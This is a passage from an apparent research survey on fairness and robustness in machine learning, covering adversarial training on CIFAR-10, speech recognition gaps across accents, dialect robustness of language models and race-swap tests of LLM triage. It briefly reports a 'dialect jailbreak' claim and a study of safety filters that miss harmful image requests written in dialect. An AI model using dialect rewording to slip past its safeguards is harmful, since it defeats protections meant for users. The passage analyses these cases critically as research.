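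A developer who knew the rates of inclusion could correct the counts by dividing each one by its rate, which gives 100 ill and 100 healthy people in each group. But the records do not contain these rates. Kusner and Loftus (2020) make the related point in *The long road to fairer algorithms* that several causal graphs can fit the same data equally well. Auditors therefore need outside evidence, such as a household survey, to tell which row of the earlier table applies or who is missing from the records.

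### Why the plain gap still matters

Many researchers define bias as a gap in performance between groups. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, use the word for any such gap. They study missed diagnoses because a patient whom the model wrongly labels healthy may get no treatment.

Whether the error was avoidable makes no difference to that patient. Yang and colleagues found that, on the Boston X-rays, CheXzero's rate of wrongly classifying ill women as healthy differed by around 20 percentage points between women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80. Even if the younger women's illnesses were harder to see, a hospital would need to know about this gap before using the model to prioritize which patients' images a radiologist reads first.

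An explained difference can also be unjust. The cost algorithm would have done well in a comparison of Black and white patients with the same score, because their costs were similar. But those costs were similar because Black patients received less care for the same illnesses. Pfohl and colleagues limit their method to cases where predicting the recorded outcome accurately serves the fairness goal, and where the data are unbiased and representative. They also note that unequal social conditions contribute to health differences between racial groups, and leave open when it is right to adjust for such differences.

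There is little reason to choose between the two comparisons. They measure different things, and Pfohl and colleagues themselves recommend using both. The plain gap is easier for hospitals to calculate and publish. Runquist urges hospital leaders to make disparities visible as the US government narrows its own requirements.

The plain gap can also show where better information would help. In the example with four levels, suppose the hospital gives everyone at the two middle levels a second test, which halves the error rate there from 40% to 20%. Accuracy rises from 66% to 82% in group 1 and from 84% to 88% in group 2, so the gap shrinks from 18 points to 6. If the test works equally well for both groups, the difference in accuracy at like inputs is zero both before and after, so that comparison would give the hospital no reason to add the test.

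## When training for robustness widens or narrows group gaps

Robust training cannot correct a label that measures the wrong thing, such as cost. When the labels are sound, its effect on group gaps depends on which changes the model is trained to handle. Group DRO trains for changes in the mix of groups. Other methods train for altered pixels, noise, or changes in how a feature relates to the label.

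### Adversarial training on ten classes of object

Adversarial training is the usual defence against small, deliberate changes to the input, such as changes to pixels that a person would not notice. Instead of the average loss on the examples as they are, it minimises

average over all examples of the highest L(f(x + δ), y) with no entry of δ larger than ε

Here L is the loss, f the model, x the image, y its label and δ the alteration. At each training step, the algorithm searches for a δ that makes the loss large, usually by taking several small steps in the direction that raises it fastest. It then updates the model on the altered image, with the original label.

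Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, tried this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs split equally among ten classes. Each colour value, which ranges from 0 to 255, could change by up to 8. The table gives error rates in percent for the two hardest and the two easiest classes.

| Class | Unaltered images, standard training | Unaltered images, adversarial training | Altered images, standard training | Altered images, adversarial training |
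|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3 | 34.8 | 100 | 82.7 |
| Dog | 10.0 | 26.9 | 100 | 66.4 |
| Ship | 3.5 | 6.4 | 100 | 40.8 |
| Car | 1.8 | 6.1 | 100 | 34.3 |

Adversarial training reduced the average error on altered images across all ten classes from 100% to 56.4%. The gap in error between cats and cars on these images grew from zero to 48 points, but this is weak evidence of harm, because the gap was zero only when the model got every image wrong, and training reduced its errors on altered cats too. The results on unaltered photographs are more worrying, because the gap tripled from 9.5 to 28.7 points and the model made three times as many errors on cats as before.

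The pattern still appears in newer models. In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) calculated, for each class in 22 publicly available robust models, a lower bound on how much alteration an average image can withstand. Cats had the lowest bound in 76% of the CIFAR-10 models, which suggests that the images are part of the cause. Models with a higher average bound also tended to have a larger difference between their best and worst classes. However, doubling every class's bound would also double this difference, so the finding does not mean that the weakest classes lost anything.

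### Why the boundary moves

Xu and colleagues explain the effect with two equally common classes, one more spread out than the other. In one dimension, both classes could follow normal distributions, the compact one with mean −1 and standard deviation 1, and the spread-out one with mean 1 and standard deviation 2. The model picks a threshold and assigns everything above it to the spread-out class.

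*Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (Tran, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) uses the same setting to study the reverse question of how requiring equal error rates affects robustness. The table below shows the thresholds given by the paper's formulas for alterations of up to 0.25, along with the resulting error rates in percent.

| Aim | Threshold | Compact class | Spread-out class | Average | Average on altered inputs |
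|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest error | 0.24 | 10.8 | 35.2 | 23.0 | 28.0 |
| Lowest error on altered inputs | 0.44 | 7.5 | 38.9 | 23.2 | 27.8 |
| Equal error rates | −0.33 | 25.2 | 25.2 | 25.2 | 31.6 |

Standard training puts the threshold where the two curves are equally high. An attacker then moves the compact class up by 0.25 and the spread-out class down by 0.25. The compact class is then denser at the threshold, so raising the threshold prevents more errors than it causes. On unaltered data, the higher threshold widens the gap between the classes from 24 points to 31. The average error barely changes, so a wider gap doesn't have to come from a less accurate model.

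Equalizing the error rates requires moving the threshold in the opposite direction. When two equally common classes have the same error rate, half of the data lie on each side of the threshold, so it is the median. The median is the point with the smallest average distance to the data, so small alterations push many examples across the threshold. Here they raise the average error by more than six points, compared with about five under standard training.

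The conflict is less severe in practice than in this example, where the model has only one number to adjust. Xu and colleagues first gave more weight to the classes that were easiest to attack. For pictures of deer, this reduced the share of correct answers that an attack could overturn, but the model made more mistakes on unaltered ones. They had more success when they also trained the weak classes against larger alterations. On altered images, the worst class's error fell from 82.7% to 69.5% and the average error fell from 56.4% to 52.7%, but the average error on unaltered images rose from 15.5% to 17.0%.

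### From classes of object to groups of people

The gap between cats and cars is a gap between labels, which does not violate equalized odds because equalized odds compares people who have the same label. But such a gap can still make a model less accurate for one group than another. Suppose the spread-out class makes up 60% of one group and 40% of another, and each class has the same error rate in both groups. The groups' overall error rates then differ by a fifth of the gap between the classes. In the example above, that difference is 4.9 points under standard training and 6.3 under adversarial training.

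There is less direct evidence about people. In *Fairness Through Robustness*, Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020) studied models that had no adversarial training and measured the distance to the decision boundary, the size of the smallest alteration that changes the model's answer. A model can be equally accurate for two groups even though its answers are easier to change for one of them. In one of their drawings, the model classifies every point correctly, but an alteration of a given size can change the answers for 70% of one group and only 30% of the other.

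This distance is hard to compute exactly for a neural network. Any successful attack gives an upper bound, and a technique that averages the model's answers over many noisy copies of an image gives a lower bound. Nanda and colleagues used both on networks that estimate age from UTKFace, a set of face photographs. Photographs of Black people tended to be closer to the boundary in all the networks, and those of Asian people farther away. With a simpler model, they found the same disadvantage for Black people but none for women.

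Their summary measure also depends on ordinary accuracy, because a photograph the model misclassifies counts as having no robustness. Some of the difference may therefore come from mistakes on unaltered photographs. In networks pretrained on other images, part of the difference was already present after a single pass through the faces, so pretraining is probably one of the causes.

Tran and colleagues used the same photographs to test whether making a model fairer makes it more vulnerable to attack. They trained networks to classify faces by ethnicity or by age, with a penalty for differences in loss between groups. A stronger penalty made results more equal across groups, but it also increased the overall error rate and left the photographs closer to the decision boundary. The share of correct predictions that an attack could overturn was up to 9% higher than under standard training. The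 same categories apparently served as both labels and groups, so although the photographs show people, the results still measure equality between labels.

They partly remedy this by capping each example's loss at 1. Without a cap, a few badly misclassified examples have very large losses, and the fairness penalty moves the boundary a long way to reduce them. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) describes a related problem for small groups. Fairness methods often give these groups more influence on training, which can make them more vulnerable to attack.

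Rivas and Frank come closest to testing adversarial training on groups of people. In their income experiment, adversarial training hardly changed the difference between the shares of men and women predicted to earn over $50,000. But on unaltered data, the share of actual high earners whom their simpler model correctly identified was 12.2 points higher for men than for women after standard training, and 17.3 points higher after adversarial training. In a small neural network, this gap went from 8.0 to 8.7 points. These are averages of only three runs, which differed by several points, so the increases are uncertain.

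When Rivas and Frank added a constraint on the shares of men and women predicted to be high earners, the second gap reversed, and the models correctly identified a larger share of high-earning women than of high-earning men, by 3.0 points in the simpler model and 8.7 in the network. High incomes are more common among men in these data, so, as in the census example, a model with equal error rates would still flag more men. A developer who wants to flag similar shares of men and women has to accept unequal error rates. These two fairness criteria would conflict even without an attack.

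### Invariance training on toxic comments

Adversarial training protects against any small change to the input. Invariance training protects against a change in what a feature indicates. It uses data from several environments, such as different hospitals or internet forums, and looks for features for which one classifier is the best choice in all of them. A common version, invariant risk minimisation, minimises

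sum over environments of [loss + λ × (slope of the loss at w = 1)²]

where w is a number that multiplies the model's output, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the output already suits an environment, a slightly larger or smaller w cannot reduce the loss there, and the slope is zero.

In *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, Adragna, Madras and colleagues (2020) applied this to comments on news articles. People had labelled 28% of the comments about Black people as toxic, compared with 11% of all comments, so a model could learn to treat any mention of Black people as a sign of toxicity. The researchers exaggerated this link in two training environments, where 80% and 90% of toxic comments mentioned Black people, compared with 20% and 10% of non-toxic comments. They reversed the link in the test environment, where 10% of toxic comments and 90% of non-toxic comments mentioned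 Black people.

A classifier that used only the mention of a group would fit the combined training data best with a weight of 1.73 (in log-odds). The best weight would be 1.39 for the first environment alone (w = 0.80) and 2.20 for the second (w = 1.27). The slope of the loss at w = 1 is therefore not zero in either environment, so the penalty pushes the model towards other features.

The table compares standard and invariance training. The equalized-odds gap is the average of the differences in false-positive and false-negative rates between comments that mention the group and comments that do not.

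| Group mentioned | Test accuracy, standard (%) | Test accuracy, invariance (%) | Equalized-odds gap, standard (points) | Equalized-odds gap, invariance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 48.2 | 58.1 | 49.6 | 29.8 |
| Muslim | 48.6 | 57.0 | 48.8 | 32.5 |
| LGBTQ | 55.7 | 60.5 | 38.2 | 23.6 |
| Mental illness or learning disability | 63.0 | 62.5 | 26.9 | 25.0 |

For the first three groups, invariance training made the model more accurate and fairer after the shift. It lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points on data like the training data, where the misleading link was still useful.

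The improvement is real but modest. Half of the test comments were toxic, so random guessing would have been right 50% of the time, and the researchers estimate that an ideal model could have reached about 80%. They also chose the settings partly by performance in the test environment, and a developer would not have that information.

The model had also apparently relied on the length of the comments. When Adragna and colleagues represented each comment by the sum of its word vectors (lists of numbers that stand for words), invariance training reached 62% accuracy in the test environment. When they used the average instead, which removes most information about length, accuracy fell to 50%, even on data like the training data. Length was related to toxicity in the same way in all three environments, but that relationship might not hold on a site with a strict character limit.

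The groups in this study are the people mentioned in the comments, so the study does not show whether a moderation system would be fair to commenters, such as those who write in a particular dialect.

### Making the loss equally flat for each group

Two groups can start with the same loss, yet one group's loss may rise faster when the data change. Suppose a shift of size d raises the loss to 0.3 + d² for men and 0.3 + 4d² for women. Both losses are 0.3 without a shift, but at d = 0.3 they are 0.39 for men and 0.66 for women. The coefficient of d² reflects the curvature of the loss.

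Wang, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust is Your Fairness?*, add a penalty for differences in curvature between groups. They combine it with a second network, like the one in the X-ray study, trained to detect the group from the model's features. They train models on the 1994 census data and measure the equalized-odds gap between men and women, this time as the sum of the two differences.

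| Training | 1994 data | 2014 data | 2015 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15.5 | 14.3 | 14.7 |
| LAFTR, an earlier fairness method | 12.0 | 14.0 | 14.8 |
| Curvature matching | 4.8 | 6.3 | 8.2 |

By 2015, LAFTR was no fairer than standard training. Curvature matching was still clearly fairer, but its gap had grown by 3.4 points, compared with 2.8 for LAFTR. Curvature matching's advantage in 2015 therefore came from starting with a smaller gap, and the experiment does not show that its fairness was more stable.

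A test on celebrity photographs is more convincing. The models predicted a person's sex, and the two groups were people the dataset labels chubby and everyone else. LAFTR and curvature matching had similar gaps on the original images, 31.0 and 31.5 points. On heavily compressed images, the gap rose to 37.5 points for LAFTR but only 33.1 for curvature matching. Both methods were about 80% accurate on the original images, compared with 86% for standard training.

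Sharpness-aware minimisation also looks for a flat region of the loss, but without regard to groups. At each step, the algorithm moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that raises the loss most, calculates the gradient there, and uses it to update the original parameters. The resulting model tends to perform better on noisy images. *FairSAM* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2025) extends the method by giving each group the same total weight and, within each group, giving more weight to the examples whose loss rises most.

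The models learned to recognise big noses from clean celebrity photographs and were tested on photographs with artificial snow. The two groups were younger and older people. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the last column gives the difference between the two groups' drops in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Training | Better-served group, clean | Better-served group, snow | Worse-served group, clean | Worse-served group, snow | Difference in loss |
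|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.7 | 84.6 | 71.7 | 63.1 | 7.5 |
| Sharpness-aware | 85.9 | 85.0 | 70.4 | 63.8 | 5.8 |
| FairSAM | 85.7 | 81.8 | 74.8 | 69.8 | 1.0 |

FairSAM raised the worse-served group's accuracy in snow by almost seven points. It also narrowed the gap between the groups by 6.5 points, but 2.8 of those points came from a larger loss for the better-served group. Much less of the improvement came from such losses in a test on blond hair with random noise added to the images. The gap between the sexes fell from 10.8 points to 0.7, and overall accuracy on the noisy images rose from 88.3% to 92.9%.

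Ordinary sharpness-aware training, which aims for robustness and has no fairness component, also narrowed the gap in losses in all four main comparisons, which included chest X-rays. It usually narrowed the gap by less than FairSAM did.

However, an equal loss of accuracy across groups is a poor goal on its own. When Dai and colleagues tested the big-nose models on a different collection of faces, FairSAM had the smallest difference in accuracy loss between groups, at 1.9 points. But it was right for only 41% of the worse-served group, when random guessing on a yes-or-no question would be right about 50% of the time. A version that applied sharpness-aware training only to that group was right for 57% of it, although the difference in accuracy loss was 18.7 points.

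### Which kind of robustness conflicts with which kind of fairness

The best-supported conflict is between adversarial training and equal accuracy across labels. For people who share a label, the evidence is much thinner.

Invariance training guarded against a change in the link between identity and toxicity. That change was also the source of the unfairness, so the training improved equalized odds. Small changes to pixels have no such connection to a group. A model trained to resist them can reduce its average error most by protecting the examples that are easiest to protect, which in CIFAR-10 were images of cars rather than cats.

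## Speech and language models across accents, dialects and stated identities

For a speech recogniser trained mostly on one accent, speech in another accent is a distribution shift. Unlike an attacker's changes to pixels, this shift is not deliberate. Speech and language models have improved greatly since 2020, so researchers can use them to test whether stronger general models close gaps between groups without special training for fairness.

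### Five commercial recognisers in 2020

Researchers usually measure a recogniser by its word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words spoken

If somebody says "the parcel has not come yet" and the transcript reads "the parcel has come yet today", the recogniser has dropped one of six words and added another, so the word error rate is 2/6, or 33%. The rate can exceed 100% if the recogniser adds many words.

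In 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues at Stanford tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers from five US cities. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) gives average error rates of 35 per 100 words for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers. The figure for Black men was over 40. According to Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers*, the systems got at least half of the words wrong in over 20% of Black speakers' samples, compared with under 2% of white speakers' samples.

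The gap between Black and white speakers seems to have come from the recognisers' acoustic models, which link sounds to words, rather than their language models, which estimate which words are likely to follow each other. African-American English has its own grammar (for example, "he a pastor" without "is"), so a language model trained on standard English might give its sentences a low probability. But the gap was just as large for phrases that Black and white speakers had said in identical words, and the language models that the researchers examined predicted the Black speakers' wording slightly better. The gap was larger for speakers who used more features of African-American English, but this fits the same explanation if those speakers also had stronger accents.

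### Fewer errors, but a larger ratio

In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested nine speech recognition models from three generations. The oldest, Wav2Vec2, turns sound into letters without a language model. OpenAI's Whisper learned both sound and wording from transcribed recordings. The newest models pass the sound to a large language model already trained on text. The researchers used about 26,000 recordings of Americans who all read the same sentences, so wording cannot explain any gap in error rates between groups. The table shows word error rates in percent for six of the models.

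| Model | White speakers | Black speakers | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2-large | 26.3 | 41.6 | 15.3 | 1.6 |
| Whisper-small | 10.5 | 18.6 | 8.1 | 1.8 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 9.4 | 10.2 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 7.6 | 12.1 | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | 4.9 | 11.7 | 6.8 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 2.8 | 8.5 | 5.7 | 3.0 |

Black speakers had the highest error rate of seven ethnic groups in all nine models. Compared with Wav2Vec2, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B makes 80% fewer errors for Black speakers and 89% fewer for white speakers. The difference between the two groups' error rates therefore shrank from 15.3 percentage points to 5.7, while the ratio of Black to white speakers' error rates rose from 1.6 to 3.0. Someone who dictates a long letter will care about the number of errors, but the ratio shows that white speakers had the larger proportional improvement.

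Whisper-large-v3 has nearly equal error rates for Black and white speakers, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B has a larger gap but makes fewer errors for both groups, so it would serve Black speakers better. Whisper's error rate for Asian speakers was only 3.3%, so its performance is less equal than the comparison between Black and white speakers suggests.

These figures are not directly comparable with those from 2020, because a sentence read aloud is easier to transcribe than an interview. A model can also have a gap in one set of recordings and none in another. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had an error rate of 6.8% for men and 3.1% for women on the shared sentences, but 8.0% for both on Common Voice, a collection of volunteer recordings.

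Common Voice also records speakers' accents, and the largest of three Whisper models had the highest error rate on Indian-accented English. On 511 recordings, the error rate fell from 17.6% for Whisper-small to 13.2% for Whisper-medium, then rose to 19.0% for Whisper-large-v3. The large model misrecognized fewer words than the other two but added many that nobody had said. In one case, it repeated "the 1st day of" over and over. Added words came to 9.6% of the words spoken in the Indian-accented recordings, compared with 1.0% in US-accented ones.

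Ginjala and colleagues suggest that accent gaps are caused by how much a model compresses the audio before the language model receives it. Among three models of similar size, the ratio between the worst-served and best-served accents was 1.8 with low compression, 2.0 with medium and 3.3 with high. The evidence is weak because there were only three models and their training data differed. The pattern also did not hold for ethnic groups, where the high-compression model had the smallest ratio.

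The researchers then degraded the recordings. Moderate background noise raised Qwen3-ASR-1.7B's error rate from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian accents but lowered it from 4.6% to 3.9% for Canadian ones. This model had the smallest accent gap on clean recordings, so a small gap without noise did not guarantee a small gap with it. Whisper-small was far more fragile. Inserting a pause a quarter as long as the recording more than quadrupled the model's error rate for African accents but barely changed the rate for Canadian accents.

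Severe damage, with 30% of each recording silenced, instead lowered the ratio of error rates between the worst-served and best-served ethnic groups in every model, because all groups now had high error rates. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B's overall error rate rose from 4.7% to 33.9%. A developer who tracked only the ratio would have concluded that fairness had improved.

### Children, older adults and Chinese accents

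In *Back to Basics*, Tay, Ma and colleagues (March 2026) tested seven speech recognisers on accented speech and on the speech of children and older adults, in English and Chinese. The table gives word error rates for English and character error rates for Chinese, in percent, for four of the recognisers.

| Model | English, accented | English, children | English, older adults | Chinese, accented | Chinese, children | Chinese, older adults |
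|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Large V3 | 4.1 | 21.7 | 0.2 | 51.0 | 52.0 | 34.0 |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 2.6 | 29.4 | 1.1 | 40.7 | 39.9 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.0 | 18.2 | 0.7 | 62.5 | 55.3 | 41.4 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 6.8 | 26.7 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 23.4 | 18.6 |

Gemini 3 Pro, one of the newest of the seven models tested, had the lowest error rate for English-speaking children and the highest for accented Chinese. Qwen2-Audio, an open model from 2024, was by far the best for accented Chinese, probably because its training data covered more varieties of Chinese. A model's general strength is therefore a weak predictor of how well it will work for a particular group.

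The columns are much harder to compare, because each uses different recordings. The accented English comes from non-native speakers, while the accented Chinese consists of regional varieties of Mandarin. The Chinese children were aged three to five, and the "older" English speakers were 50 or over. The choice of accents also matters. Whisper Large V3 had an error rate of 4.1% on the mixed accents in this test but 19.0% on the Indian accents in Ginjala and colleagues' test.

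The wording of a transcription request can also change the error rate. Tay and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the same request in ten wordings. Across these wordings, the standard deviation of its error rate was at most 0.6 points for the English groups, but 13.7 points for accented Chinese and 46.1 for Chinese children. Some of the high Chinese error rates may therefore be partly due to the wording of the request as well as difficult speech.

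Human annotators had an error rate of only 4.7% on samples from the benchmark, so most of the speech was intelligible. That average also covers adult speech with noise or echoes, so it does not show how hard the children's recordings are. Testing on synthetic voices would have hidden the high error rate on children's speech. When Tay and colleagues generated child speech from the same transcripts, Whisper Large V3 had an error rate of 3.7%, compared with 21.7% on real children. The synthetic voices had the right pitch but lacked the hesitations and unsteady pronunciation of real children.

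### Understanding a speaker and responding worse

A speech model that answers questions can fail a speaker in two ways. It can transcribe the question incorrectly, or it can transcribe it correctly and still give a worse answer because of the speaker's voice. Better transcription would fix only the first problem. A developer can test for the second by taking only the questions the model transcribed perfectly and checking whether its answers still differ between accents.

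*The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) compared the answers of three speech models to speakers with six accents. Each of 2,880 answers received a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, and these scores did not differ significantly by accent overall. In direct comparisons between two answers, however, the answers to Eastern European speakers won only 31.6% of the time, and lost more often than they won against every other accent. The direct comparisons are probably more sensitive, because most answers scored 3. The models were about equally polite to all speakers, and 88% of the comparisons for respectfulness were ties. The scores are not enough to determine whether the less helpful answers came from mishearing.

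Such differences seem to be a stable property of each model. *VIBE* (2026) ranked audio models by how strongly their answers depended on accent, then repeated the test with other recordings, sentences and first languages. The two rankings correlated at 0.76, although the second set included only 24 speakers. Accent affected answers most when people asked for advice. By contrast, *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) found nine models relatively robust to demographic factors and much more sensitive to the language used and the order of the answer options. Its questions had fixed options, which leave less room for a voice to affect the answer than open-ended advice does.

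### Dialects in writing

Tests in written dialect exclude the effects of pronunciation. For *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?*, Tran, Chau and colleagues (2026) asked people from six regions to rewrite each of 400 standard Vietnamese test items in their own dialect. The items tested whether ten language models could recognise emotions, draw inferences and answer two kinds of question about a text.

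Rewriting the text in dialect lowered the average score by 2.82 percentage points. The largest drop was 6.17 points, for the dialect of Quang Binh, Quang Tri and Hue in central Vietnam. Scores for the northern dialect rose by 0.42 points. Standard written Vietnamese is based on northern speech, so these results suggest that the models lose accuracy when the text differs from their training data, and that rewriting alone does little harm.

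The researchers also used a small language model to estimate how surprising each text was, and the results support this. The northern versions scored slightly lower than the originals, while the versions from Quang Binh to Hue scored over three times as high. The six dialects ranked in almost the same order by surprise as by lost accuracy.

Stronger models lost fewer points on the dialects. Averaged over the six dialects, the loss was about 4.5 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, 2.7 for a Qwen2.5 model fourteen times as large, and 1.0 for GPT-4o, which had the highest score on standard Vietnamese. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and with only 100 items per task, a one-point loss is hard to distinguish from chance. Some of the loss may also come from the rewriting, since reviewers judged that 6.5% of the rewrites did not preserve the meaning and another 21.4% preserved it only partly.

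Tests in African-American English have found similar weaknesses. *ReDial*, a 2025 benchmark that Tran and colleagues summarise, contains over 1,200 reasoning problems, including mathematics and programming, each written in both standard and African-American English. The models tested were often unreliable on the African-American English versions.

In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) measured such losses on easier tasks. When they replaced standard inputs with African-American English versions, scores fell from 68.4 to 56.1 for Qwen3-8B, from 52.9 to 43.2 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 62.8 to 52.8 for Gemma-3-4B. To reduce these losses, they trained the models further on text and speech from 18 English-speaking regions, including India, Jamaica and Nigeria, then on ordinary examples of instructions and answers.

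The training raised Qwen's score on African-American English to 65.6, slightly above its new score of 64.0 on standard English. The same training lowered both of Gemma's scores, by 9.1 points on African-American English and 12.0 points on standard English. Gemma's gap narrowed from 10.0 points to 7.1 only because its score on standard English fell further, which is levelling down, as in some of the X-ray models.

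### Comparing dialect with typos

A model may do worse on dialect because it does worse on any unusual text, or because it has learned to associate particular dialect features with something bad. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) separated these explanations in *Not Safe for All*, a study of filters that block requests for violent or sexual images.

They started with 4,616 image descriptions in standard English, about half of them harmful, and had a language model translate each into five dialects. They then made a third version by adding random typos to the standard text. A program adjusted the number of typos until the text was as far from the original as the dialect version was, according to a model that represents the meaning of text as a list of numbers. If a filter reacts only to unusual text, typos and dialect should have similar effects, so

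dialect-specific effect = change with dialect − change with typos.

The table shows percentage-point changes in the share of descriptions that three filters flagged. NSFW-T and LatentGuard are published research tools, and OpenAI offers its moderation system as a service.

| Filter and type of description | Dialect | Change with dialect | Change with typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T, harmless | Chicano English | +28.2 | −0.1 |
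| NSFW-T, harmless | African-American English | +16.8 | 0.0 |
| NSFW-T, harmless | Indian English | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| LatentGuard, harmless | African-American English | +4.3 | +3.1 |
| OpenAI moderation, harmful | Jamaican English | −4.6 | −2.8 |

NSFW-T flagged 15.6% of harmless descriptions in standard English and 43.8% of the same descriptions in Chicano English. Typos had almost no effect on NSFW-T, so unusual text alone cannot explain the increase. But typos account for almost three quarters of LatentGuard's extra flags and for 61% of the drop in OpenAI's detection of harmful requests in Jamaican English. Making the filters more robust to noisy text might therefore help LatentGuard and OpenAI's filter, but probably not NSFW-T.

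The harmless descriptions in Indian English were about as far from the originals as those in Singaporean English, but NSFW-T flagged only the Singaporean versions noticeably more often than the originals. The filter therefore appears to react to particular words or constructions rather than to distance from the originals, much as the toxicity classifiers reacted to mentions of Black people.

However, some of those words may not be features of dialect. No native speakers wrote or checked the translations, and some translations added slang. In one example, a "dynamic jump trick" on a skateboard became "a sick jump trick and stuff", and the filter's score rose from 0.05 to 0.92. A comparison with informal standard English would separate the effect of dialect from that of casual language. The typos also match the dialects only on one model's measure of distance, which may not reflect how unusual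 the text is to each filter.

Kim and colleagues then retrained NSFW-T on different mixes of standard English and dialect. With no dialect in the training data, accuracy on the worst group was 68.2%. It rose to 84.6% when 0.5% of the examples were in dialect, and to 99.5% when 1% were. At 0.5%, sampling equally from every group in each training step raised worst-group accuracy to 90.8%, and group DRO raised it to 91.5%. Results varied by more than 16 points between repeated runs, so neither gain is certain, and group DRO's worst-group objective added a negligible amount beyond equal sampling. The near-perfect scores are probably higher than a developer could expect with real users, because the same language model translated both the training and the test examples.

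### Saying who you are and sounding like it

Users can state their background, and their dialect may also suggest it. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, to complete about 2,200 sentences from Wikipedia on politics, religion, race and gender. In some requests, the user said he was a Black, white or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In others, the user gave no such details but wrote the instruction in African-American English, Singaporean English or standard English.

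Qwen never refused. Gemma failed to complete the sentence 1,743 times, but it explicitly refused in only 38 of these cases. Usually, it gave an evasive reply, such as a request for the full prompt. It gave 630 evasive replies when the user said he was Black, compared with 116 when he wrote in African-American English and 16 when he wrote in Singaporean English. Haq and Saldías call this a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that writing in dialect bypasses the model's safeguards.

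Standard English requests without personal details received 95 evasive replies, slightly fewer than those in African-American English, so African-American English did not make the model more willing to answer. This suggests that most of the difference came from the added sentence about the user, which may have made the request look incomplete. Singaporean English did reduce evasive replies, but the researchers wrote only one instruction in each dialect, so the wording of that instruction could be responsible.

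Differences in tone were also small. On a scale from 0 to 1, answers were 0.006 more negative for requests in African-American English than for requests in standard English, and 0.016 more negative for requests in Singaporean English.

Comparing users who said they were Black with users who said they were white is more informative, because their requests differ in only one word. After accounting for the difficulty of each sentence, Haq and Saldías estimated that the word "Black" raised the chance of a refusal or evasive reply by 7.5 percentage points.

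### One word as a test of robustness and fairness

Changing only the word that states a person's race tests both robustness and fairness. It shows whether a decision stays the same when an irrelevant part of the input changes, and whether two people who differ only in race receive the same treatment. A single pair of answers settles both questions for that case, but across many cases a model can be unstable without having an average gap between the groups. This happens if the word "Black" makes a decision more favourable as often as it makes it less favourable.

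In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) applied this test to emergency triage, in which staff decide how soon each patient needs care. They used 120 real emergency cases and changed only the word for the patient's race. Five language models rated urgency on a standard scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The table shows how often each model's rating differed between the Black and white versions of a case, out of 1,440 comparisons per model.

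| Model | Ratings that changed | Black version more urgent | White version more urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 10.6% | 127 | 26 |
| MedGemma | 8.1% | 93 | 24 |
| Llama | 7.6% | 99 | 11 |
| Qwen3 | 7.3% | 80 | 25 |
| Phi-4 | 6.2% | 63 | 26 |

The second column measures robustness, and the difference between the last two columns measures the group gap. Some changes are random, because the models can rate the same text differently when they see it twice. But random changes should go in both directions about equally often. For Llama, that would mean about 55 each way, but the actual counts were 99 and 11. This imbalance separates the effect of race from ordinary instability, as the typos did for the image filters.

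A patient was therefore more likely to wait when identified as white, even though the rest of the record was the same. The cost algorithm disadvantaged Black patients, so the direction of a gap in one medical system does not predict its direction in another.

A comparison of accuracy between groups would have missed this. On the 60 cases with a reference rating, the average error differed between Black and white versions by at most 0.034 levels. Equal errors can hide different treatment. For example, if the right rating is 3 and the model gives 2 to the Black version and 4 to the white one, both ratings are off by one level, but the same patient's urgency ratings differ by two. The actual differences were much smaller, with the largest average gap in a final decision at 0.069 levels, or about seven levels per 100 patients.

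### Why a team of models does not average out the gap

If a hospital had several copies of a model discuss each case, their random errors would tend to cancel out, but a tendency shared by all the copies would not. Wang and colleagues tested teams of five copies with four structures for exchanging opinions. In all 20 combinations of model and structure, the average final decision was more urgent for Black patients. For every model, discussion did not narrow the gap under at least one structure, but no structure was consistently the best or worst.

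Telling the team to be fair at the final step did not help. Removing all mention of race from the information used at that step did not help either, because the first ratings already reflected race. If a copy has rated a patient 2 instead of 3 because of race, removing the mention of race later does not change that rating.

The most effective remedy gave each of the five copies a different version of the patient: Black, white, Hispanic, Asian or with no race stated. The copies then compared their ratings and agreed on a decision. Wang and colleagues report that this reduced the disparity by 67% to 94% when every copy could see the others' ratings in each round. But they measured the disparity differently for the two kinds of team. For the ordinary teams, it is the gap between final decisions on two versions of a patient. The mixed team makes only one decision per patient, so its disparity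 is the gap between the members who saw the Black and white versions.

A hospital could also remove the word stating a patient's race before any copy of the system receives the case. The system would then pass the one-word test automatically, but it might still infer race from other details. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that bias in triage can persist even after such clues are removed.

### Choosing instructions for the worst-served users

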